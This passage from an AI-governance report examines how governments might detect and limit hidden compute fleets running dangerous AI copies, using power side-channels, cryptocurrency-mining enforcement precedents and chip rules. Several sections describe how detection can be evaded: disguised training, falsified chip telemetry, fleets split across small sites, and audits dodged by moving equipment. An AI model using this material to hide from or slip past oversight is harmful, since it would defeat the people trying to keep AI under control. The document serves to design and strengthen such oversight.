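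If a fleet runs on rented chips, only the cloud provider's records would show it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that providers can already use the data they keep for billing to identify customers who are probably training large models. Such customers rent many chips connected by a high-bandwidth network. A customer running independent copies doesn't need that network, and may look like any other company that offers an AI service. If the customer rents from several providers, none of them sees the whole fleet.

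Splitting a single model between sites is harder. A language model passes each token through a long series of layers, so the sites have to send each other intermediate results for every token. If these results take up 14 kilobytes per token, a plausible size for a model with a trillion weights, a copy running at 35 tokens per second would send about 4 megabits per second from one site to the next. Over a link of 5 kilobits per second, sending the results for a single token would take more than 20 seconds. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* likewise describes links of a few kilobits per second as almost useless for splitting a model.

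Distance also slows each copy down, even over a fast link. If every token needs five transfers of 20 milliseconds each, the copy can't produce more than ten tokens per second. Long prompts add to the delay because each transfer between sites must carry more than 100 megabytes of intermediate results for an 8,000-token prompt.

These limits matter only for an AI too large for one server. Kimi K2.6 fits on eight H100s, which draw roughly 10 kW, so its owner has no reason to split it across servers. A brain-like AI that needed 1,000 closely connected chips per copy would be much easier to find, since every site running a copy would need about a megawatt.

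### Can inspectors tell training from inference?

Once inspectors have located the chips, they may need to find out what they are used for. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow inference with existing models but restrict new training.

Power use can help distinguish training from inference. During a large training run, the chips alternate, usually about once a second, between heavy computation and exchanging results, which draws less power. Inference has no such regular cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing.

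In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen. It was less reliable against some attempts to disguise training, though additional rules restored much of the accuracy. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

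Chips also report their own power use, temperature and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to identify training with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to about 43% in the hardest disguised case. The method needs no extra sensor. Its main weakness is that the readings pass through software the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could falsify them.

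In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a chip's supply current while it did work its operator had declared, then monitored the chip for anything that didn't match. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 chips each produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. The method can also fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model during the original recording.

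Inspectors would find it more practical to put one meter on a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks the rhythm of training in power use, even as that rhythm drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to produce an equally good model. But the power data was simulated, and other equipment that works in a regular cycle can also trigger the detector.

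All these methods require a meter or chip readings at a known site, so they can't find a hidden one. They are also less useful when training is cheap, because the dangerous fleet would be doing inference. Power use might show that chips are running an AI, but these studies give no way to tell a criminal's copies from a company's customer service AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike. A brain-like AI that keeps learning as it works might show little difference between the two.

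### Where the detection limit probably lies

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner isn't trying to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that. With active concealment, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. In copies, these limits are:

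| FLOP/s per copy | Copies on 10,000 H100-equivalents | Copies on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10^15 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10^17 | 100 | 1,000 |

The lower limit could easily be several times too high or too low. It relies on one small test, and nobody outside intelligence agencies knows how well those agencies can combine satellite images with intercepted messages and informants. It also applies to a single site, so a fleet spread across several sites could be larger and still go undetected. The draft treaty would require monitoring for any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/600 of the lower limit. Inspectors would therefore have to find most small clusters through declarations, sales records and informants.

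A fleet is hardest to detect when a state is hiding its own. The state can keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace, withhold electricity records and refuse inspections, which leaves other countries with satellites and spies. Scher and Thiergart also think a state may be able to generate substantial power covertly. For a capable state, a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is probably too optimistic, and tens of thousands at one site seems more realistic.

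A private group has far fewer advantages if the government where it operates wants to find it. Police can obtain electricity and sales records, search buildings and pose as chip dealers. The detection limit might then fall to around 1,000 H100-equivalents or lower, though no published work seems to have tested this. The closest real-world precedent is the search for illegal cryptocurrency mines.

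Many private groups would run out of money before their fleets were large enough for satellites to detect. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate, 1,000 would cost about $31 million and 10,000 over $300 million. A group with $500,000 could still run 160 copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each, on two servers that together use less power than many shops.

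## What do bans on cryptocurrency mining show about finding scattered hardware?

Police and power companies in several countries have spent years searching for illegal cryptocurrency mines. A mine is a room or building full of computers, which the owner often wants to hide, so these searches give some idea of how a hunt for hidden AI hardware might go.

Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, records payments in a public ledger that no bank or company keeps. Computers around the world compete to add the next block of payments, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Each computer combines the block's data with a trial number, puts the result through a fixed formula and checks whether the output is below a target. The only known way to get an output that low is to keep trying numbers. Miners call the number of attempts per second the hashrate, and large hashrates are usually given in exahashes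 per second (EH/s), or 10^18 attempts per second.

A cryptocurrency mine resembles a fleet of independent AI copies. It consists of many identical machines that run day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The machines exchange little data, so the owner can put them anywhere with power and a basic internet connection. Before China banned mining, many Chinese miners moved with the seasons. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, reports that Sichuan's share of the country's mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1% during the rainy season of 2020, when hydropower there was cheap, while Xinjiang's share fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

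### China's ban

China banned mining in June 2021, and global hashrate fell by 38% that month. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, notes that this was roughly China's share just before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners switched off together. In July and August, China's reported share was zero. In September it jumped to 22%, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022).

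The real comeback was probably less sudden. The centre gets its figures from mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. The pools can see each miner's internet address, and they give the centre totals for each country. According to the centre's description of its method, the sample covers only 32–38% of the world's hashrate, and miners can disguise their location by routing traffic through another country. In August 2021, Ireland and Germany together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining, although Rauchs knew of little or no evidence of growing activity there.

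The centre thinks many Chinese miners never stopped. They hid behind foreign addresses at first, then grew confident enough to use local ones again, which gave them faster connections and so lost them fewer rewards. Others used off-grid electricity or split their machines among small, scattered sites.

The centre's map ends in January 2022. Later estimates come from Hashrate Index, the data service of Luxor, a company that sells mining equipment and services. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes its method as a blend of data from pools, sales of mining machines and the spread of certain control software. The table combines the two series, with the latest figures from Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and from Philpot (2026), in the *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* for the third quarter of 2026:

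| Date | China's share of world mining | China's hashrate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | | Pool addresses |
| April 2021 | 46% | | Pool addresses |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Pool addresses |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Pool addresses |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s | Pool addresses |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index's blend |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index's blend |

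China's share had been falling for well over a year before the ban, so the ban can't explain the whole decline. A country's share can also fall while its mining grows. China's hashrate in mid-2026 was almost three times its January 2022 level, though its power use rose by less because newer machines make more attempts with the same electricity.

Figures from Russia can be used to convert this roughly into power. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, in *Крипта стоит на месте* (2026), puts the capacity of Russian mines at 2.3 to 2.7 gigawatts, and Hashrate Index estimated their output at 160 EH/s. At the same ratio, China's remaining mines would draw 1.7 to 1.9 gigawatts, the same power as 1.7 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents. That is a lot of hardware still running five years after a ban, in a country whose government watches its citizens closely.

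Local officials may know about and tolerate some of this mining, and the estimates can't separate those mines from ones that inspectors missed. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that people in the industry mostly accept that mining never entirely left China. China's hashrate fell by about 4% in the most recent quarter. Philpot attributes this decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, but low profits may be enough to explain it, since the world's hashrate fell by 6.3% in the same quarter.

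The ban also moved a lot of mining abroad. The world's hashrate had almost fully recovered by December 2021 and reached a record in February 2022. The United States' share rose from 17% in April 2021 to 38% in January 2022. This was a partial success for a government that wanted to free up electricity or control its financial system. A national ban on running a dangerous AI would achieve much less if the operators moved, because the AI could do the same harm from another country.

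### Rewards for informants in Iran

Iran licenses mining, but its heavily subsidised electricity makes unlicensed mining very profitable. *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal*, an article from the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, cites official figures that more than 95% of the country's 427,000 active machines are unlicensed and that these use over 1,400 megawatts. In Tehran Province, inspectors found 104 illegal mines with 1,465 machines. Most illegal miners pose as factories to get cheap industrial power, and some have dug tunnels or buried their machines.

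Iran pays people who report unauthorized mines. The Iranian news agency ILNA's *افزایش دو برابری پاداش معرفی ماینرهای غیرمجاز* reports that the reward rose from 1.5 million to 3 million toman for each of the first ten machines. It is 2 million for each of the next ten and still 1.5 million for each machine beyond that. The energy ministry concentrated the increase on the first ten because the mines inspectors found averaged fewer than ten machines. Iran was still offering rewards in June 2026, as Combs (2026) reports in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn*.

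Larger mines also turn up in cities. Tehran's power company, which looks for mines through monitoring and reports from residents, found 110 machines in a commercial unit, according to ILNA's *کشف و ضبط مرکز غیرمجاز استخراج رمز ارز*. The miners had a Starlink satellite terminal, which could have kept their internet traffic off Iranian networks.

Nobody outside the government can easily tell what share of the mines inspectors have found, because estimates of the total conflict. Hashrate Index put Iran at only about 9 EH/s at the start of 2026. If the country's miners used 1,400 megawatts to produce that, they needed about ten times as much electricity per attempt as Russian miners. Old machines would explain some of the difference. Officials also have a motive to exaggerate, since they blame illegal miners for power shortages.

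In late February 2026, American and Israeli strikes damaged Iran's energy infrastructure, and Philpot estimates that mining fell to about 2 EH/s. The loss of reliable power shut down far more machines than inspectors found in Tehran Province. On 2 December 2026, parliament approved the first article of a bill with harsher penalties, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Unlicensed miners would repay two to four times the cost of the energy they used and lose their equipment, and repeat offenders could go to prison.

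### Looking for stolen electricity in Malaysia

Mining is legal in Malaysia, but many miners steal power by bypassing the meter. The national utility identified nearly 14,000 such sites between 2020 and 2025, and yearly cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent* by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Some of that growth may come from better searching. A deputy minister said in May 2026 that the thefts cost about 700 million ringgit a year, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

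Miners who steal electricity leave evidence that paying customers don't. A utility can measure the electricity it sends to a neighbourhood, subtract what its customers' meters record, and send inspectors where too much is missing. Malaysian teams have also used drones with thermal cameras to look for unusually hot buildings, and handheld sensors to check power use from the street.

Malaysian authorities carried out 3,049 raids from 2022 to May 2026, roughly two a day, and seized 75,578 machines and made 629 arrests, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). At least 79% of the raids therefore ended without an arrest. An operator who escapes can buy new machines and start again, and an AI operator would probably still have a copy of the weights.

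Landlords can be useful witnesses, because miners often rent. After seizing 75 machines in the town of Teluk Intan in July 2026, police told property owners to check their tenants' backgrounds and watch how they used the premises, according to Malay Mail's *Police seize 75 bitcoin mining machines in Teluk Intan power theft raid* (2026). The same month, police in Johor found 71 machines that had been running for about a month in four rented premises, and arrested a manager and two technicians, according to The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026).

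In 2025, Thai investigators dismantled three larger networks and seized more than 6,390 machines. One network had about 1,900 machines in several warehouses and used about €575,000 worth of electricity a month, but paid for only a small part of it.

### Narrower bans, and bans with exceptions

Kosovo banned all mining in January 2022, during an energy crisis. Police seized hundreds of machines within weeks, many of them in the Serb-majority north, where residents had not paid for electricity for two decades. Kosovo is small, and the north was the obvious place to start searching. It is unclear how much mining continued.

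Russia has banned mining in about ten regions since January 2025 and allows it in most others, so a miner can often move legally instead of hiding. The country still had about 15.5% of the world's mining at the end of 2025. Companies interviewed by Kommersant blamed the slowdown in Russian mining on the price of bitcoin, the strong rouble and the cost of power. National totals don't show whether miners in the banned regions complied.

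New York State almost entirely avoided the problem of finding mines. In November 2022 it began a two-year pause on new permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supply mines on the same site. Regulators only had to refuse applications from plants they already knew about. The law didn't affect mines that bought power from the grid, and existing plants could keep operating. The law is a useful model for regulating large, visible AI data centres, but not hidden ones.

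Venezuela reaffirmed a nationwide ban in May 2026, but its hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. Philpot reports, citing an earlier Hashrate Index analysis, that the state runs most of the country's mines. The ban mainly affects private miners who use the residential grid. A government that banned private AI fleets might likewise keep its own.

### How small a site can inspectors find?

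Satellite searches can find sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, by the previous section's estimate. Police and power companies have found mines hundreds of times smaller. The next table assumes 3 kilowatts per mining machine, about the average implied by Iran's official figures, and 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Its copy counts are for a brain-like AI that needs 10^14 FLOP/s.

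| Mine | Machines | Power, and H100-equivalents with the same power | Copies these could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mine found in Iran | Under 10 | Under 30 kW | Under 300 |
| Average of the four premises in Johor | 18 | 54 kW | 540 |
| Average raid in Malaysia | 25 | 75 kW | 750 |
| Teluk Intan | 75 | 225 kW | 2,250 |
| Commercial unit in Tehran | 110 | 330 kW | 3,300 |

Based on these numbers, a determined government can probably find private sites of well under 1,000 H100-equivalents on its own territory. But the numbers cover only the mines that inspectors found, and the detection limit depends just as much on the mines they missed. Iran's officials believe that hundreds of thousands of unlicensed machines are still running. No country has shown that it can reliably find sites of 30 kilowatts, though inspectors can sometimes find one.

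The searches also took time. The machines in Johor drew about as much power as 200 H100s, which could run 2,000 copies of the AI in the table. A month would be more than enough time for a cyberattack that might take one server about a day.

### An AI fleet can pay for its electricity

Most of the methods that work against miners depend on the economics of mining. In mid-2026, a miner with a thousandth of an EH/s earned a little over $30 a day, according to Philpot. At Russia's ratio of power to hashrate, that is 8 or 9 cents of revenue per kilowatt-hour. Many miners can't make a profit at normal electricity prices, so they look for subsidized power or steal it. In the Johor case, the stolen electricity was worth between two-thirds and five-sixths of what police thought the machines had earned.

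AI work earns far more per kilowatt-hour than cryptocurrency mining. At the 2024 prices used earlier in this report, an H100 rents for about $2.50 an hour and uses roughly one kilowatt-hour in that time, so customers pay around 30 times what a miner earns from the same electricity. An AI copy that ran on a tenth of an H100 and earned $22,000 a year would make about $25 per kilowatt-hour, 300 times what a miner earns.

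An AI operator could therefore pay full price for electricity in any city, or even run a diesel generator. Inspectors would then lose the best clue they have in Malaysia, which is missing electricity. Miners in Iran and Malaysia also gather where power is cheap or easy to steal, so inspectors know where to look. An operator hiding AI hardware could choose locations for secrecy instead.

Legal mining companies have noticed the difference in value too. Philpot reports that listed miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, based on a survey of 49 mining firms, warns that AI needs much more capital than mining, according to CoinGeek. Confiscation would hurt owners of AI hardware more because it is expensive, which gives governments one advantage. A raid on a site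 with 75 H100s would cost the owner over $2 million at 2025 prices. Gaming cards would be much cheaper to replace, if they were good enough for the work.

### No public record, and many lawful uses

Anyone can estimate the total amount of bitcoin mining. The ledger shows how quickly miners find new blocks and how difficult each one was, which is enough to estimate the number of attempts per second. After China's ban, people outside the country could watch the total fall within weeks and then recover. They also had imperfect records from the mining pools.

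Private inference leaves no such record, because someone running a copy on their own server doesn't have to report to a pool or publish the results. Chip sales show roughly how many H100-equivalents exist, but not how many copies are running on them or what the copies are doing. If a ban on certain AI systems drove half the operators underground, the government might believe that those operators had all stopped.

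A mine is also easier to recognise than a dangerous AI fleet. The specialised chips in bitcoin machines do nothing useful except mine, so when Iranian inspectors find 110 of these machines in a commercial unit, they only need to ask whether the owner has a licence. Graphics chips have many lawful uses, including games, film effects, scientific research and ordinary AI services. An inspector who found 110 of them would have to work out what they were running, and somebody could switch them to other work before the inspector arrived. If every large group of AI chips needed a licence, inspectors could check for one, much as they do in Iran, but a single gaming PC would still look like millions of others.

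Governments would probably try harder to find a dangerous AI than to find electricity thieves. They could offer larger rewards, use intelligence agencies and cooperate across borders. Utilities and police made only a moderate effort in the mining cases, so a search for AI hardware might find more. However, AI operators who expected such a search would probably hide more carefully than miners do.

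### How many misses a ban can afford

A government that bans mining to save electricity gets most of what it wants if 80% of the machines stop. Stopping 80% would also work against most of the danger from AI that needs millions of copies to do harm, because cutting a population from a million to 200,000 would greatly reduce its economic and military power. But if a group needs only 50 copies on a server or two to be dangerous, closing down four of five such groups leaves the fifth as dangerous as before.

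Suppose that several groups are each running a few dangerous copies and that inspectors have the same independent chance, p, of finding each group in time. The chance of finding all n groups is p^n:

| Chance of finding each group | Chance of finding all 10 groups | Chance of finding all 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

No mining ban is known to have come close to a 99% success rate. China's share of world mining fell by about half between April 2021 and January 2022, and inspectors in Iran and Malaysia keep finding new sites after years of raids. A ban with an 80% success rate would still prevent some attacks, and the risk of losing expensive hardware would deter some people from trying. But if a single group could cause a catastrophe, a government couldn't rely on inspectors to find every server.

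## Which rules could limit the hardware used to run AI?

Governments have few rules about running AI. Most of the rules in force or under discussion in the United States are meant to keep advanced chips away from China. The most thorough proposal, MIRI's draft international agreement, is mainly about training. These measures can still limit inference, because the same chips are used for both training and inference.

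How well a rule works depends on how much hardware a dangerous operation needs. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that every policy on training may have a size below which governments can't enforce it, and the same is probably true of inference. The table shows how well each kind of rule would work against operations of three sizes: one gaming card, 100 H100-equivalents (about $3 million at 2025 prices) and 10,000 H100-equivalents (over $300 million).

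| Rule | Status in late 2026 | One gaming card | 100 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspect chip clusters | Draft agreement only | Not covered | Covered, but hard to find | Covered, and fairly easy to find |
| License chips that foreign data centres rent to certain customers | US rule in force | Not covered | Below the threshold | Covered if the customer is from a listed country |
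| Restrict exports of AI chips and memory | Partly in force, stricter bills pending | Little effect | Few enough to smuggle | Slower and more expensive to obtain |
| Check where chips are | US bill pending | Not the target | Shows location, not use | Shows location, not use |
| Add duties for widely used AI | In the EU AI Act | No effect | No effect without many users | No effect without many users |
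| Limit gaming cards | Some export limits | Affects only future sales | No effect on data-centre chips | No effect on data-centre chips |

### Registering and inspecting chip clusters

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and either could veto decisions by its technical staff. The coalition would deny AI chips to countries that didn't join. If sanctions didn't stop a forbidden project, members could go as far as seizing or disabling its hardware.

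The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could do smaller runs without permission. The coalition could make exceptions for work it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

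To enforce these limits, the coalition would monitor hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be at a declared site. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, exchanged data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network. Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this would be very burdensome, because many companies already rent chips that way.

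Inspectors at the declared sites could use cameras and power meters, or repeat some of the computing to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

People could keep using existing models at these sites. Scher and colleagues wanted to preserve the benefits of current AI services, and in August 2025 they didn't think running existing models could do much to bring about superintelligence. They also thought it was too late to stop people from using models whose weights were already public. For older models, the draft therefore bans only further training with more than 10^23 FLOP.

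Scher and colleagues accept that this approach would fail if somebody trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Governments would then have to control inference too, which would take more invasive measures. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether chips are training a new model, but the researchers say it is unclear how hard it would be to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work.

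It is unclear how easily inspectors could find sites with 1,000 chips, and the search may become quite difficult below 100. The duty to register would therefore work best against large companies. A criminal group with 100 chips would be breaking the rules, but inspectors might never find it.

### Is a limit of 16 chips too low?

One reader of the proposal objected that the limit of 16 H100s was much too strict and suggested about 64. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take nearly 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reply was that the agreement is meant to prevent runs above 10^24 FLOP, a threshold 500 times lower. With 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, 16 H100s could reach that threshold in two years and 10^22 FLOP in about a week.

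This answer works well for language models, but even 16 uninspected chips may be too many for a brain-like AI. If Byrnes is right about the brain, those chips could train such an AI in 46 days and then run about 160 copies of it. The training run would use 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would legally need approval, but no inspector would be watching the chips.

The limit also had a gap, because a developer could divide thousands of chips among many small sites, train on different data at each one and combine the results over the internet. The draft already banned this, but an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a simulation of such networks and a broader definition of a cluster, under which chips with more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s,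 would also have to be registered. According to MIRI, this would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites. The developer would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one, so somebody would probably report the network.

MIRI added the memory limit to prevent training, but it may be even more useful against inference, since a chip's memory usually limits how fast it generates text. For example, Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has 96 GB of memory but only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. An owner could keep about 107 H20s at an unmonitored site under the original definition, but only 13 under the memory limit.

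Even with this change, a hidden inference fleet would be easier to run than a hidden training network. An owner could split 10,000 H100s among 625 sites with 16 each, far fewer sites than the tens of thousands that training would take. If the copies worked independently, an inspector who found one site might find nothing there leading to the others.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, because better algorithms would make any fixed limit on hardware less effective. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower a limit of 16 chips to less than one chip within three years to keep preventing the same abilities, and ordinary home computers would eventually be dangerous.

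The draft would therefore restrict work on:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- ways to train AI across scattered sites
- kinds of AI other than machine learning
- better AI chips and ways of making them

Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as discovering drugs.

To enforce the restrictions, governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some aren't ready to use.

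The agreement would be weakest against discoveries that could make training cheap. Scher and colleagues expect alternatives to deep learning to need far less computing, and write that the agreement "would not be robust to their success". They concede that such a project might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware. Interviewing 5,000 people at large companies wouldn't reveal what a small university group was doing.

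A ban on research would also burden people who meant no harm, since nobody can be sure in advance which ideas will make AI cheaper. American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government, but whether this is constitutional remains unresolved. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and suggest introducing it in stages.

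### Checks on customers who rent chips

A group can run an AI on rented chips. For nearly twenty years, American cloud companies could assume that renting computing power to a foreign customer didn't count as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese company that wasn't allowed to buy certain chips could therefore rent them in another country.

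In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

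The threshold is 12 million units of Total Processing Performance, an American measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. Scher and colleagues score an H100 at 15,840, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Officials can add up the chips in linked data centres, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting an order. Data centres that already served these customers had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

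The rule would apply to a Chinese company that wanted to rent 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, but not to one that wanted 100. A customer just below the threshold could still run about 7,500 copies of an AI that needs 10^14 FLOP/s. The rule also depends on who the customer is rather than what it does, so a criminal group with a front company in Europe could rent any number of chips without triggering it, as long as the front company had no parent in a listed country.

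The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips, not just their shipment to data centres. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Nvidia has reportedly said it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

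Governments could instead require cloud providers to identify every large customer, foreign or domestic, and report how many chips it used. This would make it much harder for a group to rent 10,000 chips unnoticed. A threshold of 100 chips would also catch smaller groups, but it would cover many ordinary businesses too, and officials would have little information to tell the two apart. The rule would not cover groups that own their hardware.

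### Exports of AI chips and memory

American policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a faster version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

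Congress may take some of these decisions away from the administration. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require exporters to get a licence for chips above one performance limit and ban sales to certain countries of chips above another, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A later draft would permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. The Senate included the bill and two other chip bills in its version of the annual defence law, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, lawmakers were still revising the text.

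Export controls can limit how much AI a whole country runs, but a small group needs so few chips that it could smuggle them. The US Senate has passed a separate bill to encourage people to report smuggling. Informants could receive 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That could be far more than Iran pays people who report cryptocurrency mines, and it might persuade a supplier's employee to report smuggling.

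The controls may also encourage other countries to make their own chips, and governments lose influence over hardware when buyers can get it elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by someone who was in Congress at the time, compares the chip bills with satellite export rules from 1998. Those rules encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. The piece adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. It doesn't show how much of this growth export controls caused, and China had already wanted its own chip industry for years.

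Memory may be easier to control than finished chips. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which holds the weights and delivers them to the processor quickly. MIRI notes that two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate its production. Inspectors at their factories could count the memory as it left and track it to the companies that assemble AI chips. The draft agreement includes such monitoring and would let the coalition limit how many AI chips are made each year.

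The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024. The MATCH Act, another of the bills in the defence law, would make it harder for China to replace those imports. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that the bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and is meant to stop companies such as the memory makers CXMT and YMTC from moving tools between factories to get around the rules. American allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules or face new US controls on their own exports.

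Limits on high-bandwidth memory would affect inference directly and would be hard for a country to avoid while only three companies made most of it. They would constrain a small group less. Ten thousand H100s contain only about 0.05% of the memory in all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, so the group could buy or steal used chips even if inspectors tracked every new one. The limits also wouldn't affect gaming cards and ordinary workstations, which don't need high-bandwidth memory.

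### Location checks and limits built into chips

The Chip Security Act, the third bill in the Senate's version of the defence law, is meant to detect when exported chips have been moved to a forbidden country. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a way to check where chips are. One method is to have chips respond to signals from servers at known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server.

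Chipmakers disagree about whether this would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents them, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this. In late November, it announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were, which suggests it considers some form of checking possible.

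The bill might not require location signals. A House committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea reports in *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) that this version doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown. The Commerce Department could accept periodic audits instead. Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sensible, and surprise audits would be an easy improvement.

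Even a perfect check of where chips are located would do little to stop dangerous inference, because a group running a hostile AI on 100 chips in an approved country would pass it.

The draft agreement would also let the coalition restrict the speed of chips, their memory bandwidth or the connections between them. Slow connections would make training difficult but leave most inference possible, which suits an agreement meant to keep current AI services running. Because most inference would still work, slow connections wouldn't stop someone from running thousands of independent copies of an AI, but they could stop a brain-like AI that needed 1,000 closely connected chips for each copy.

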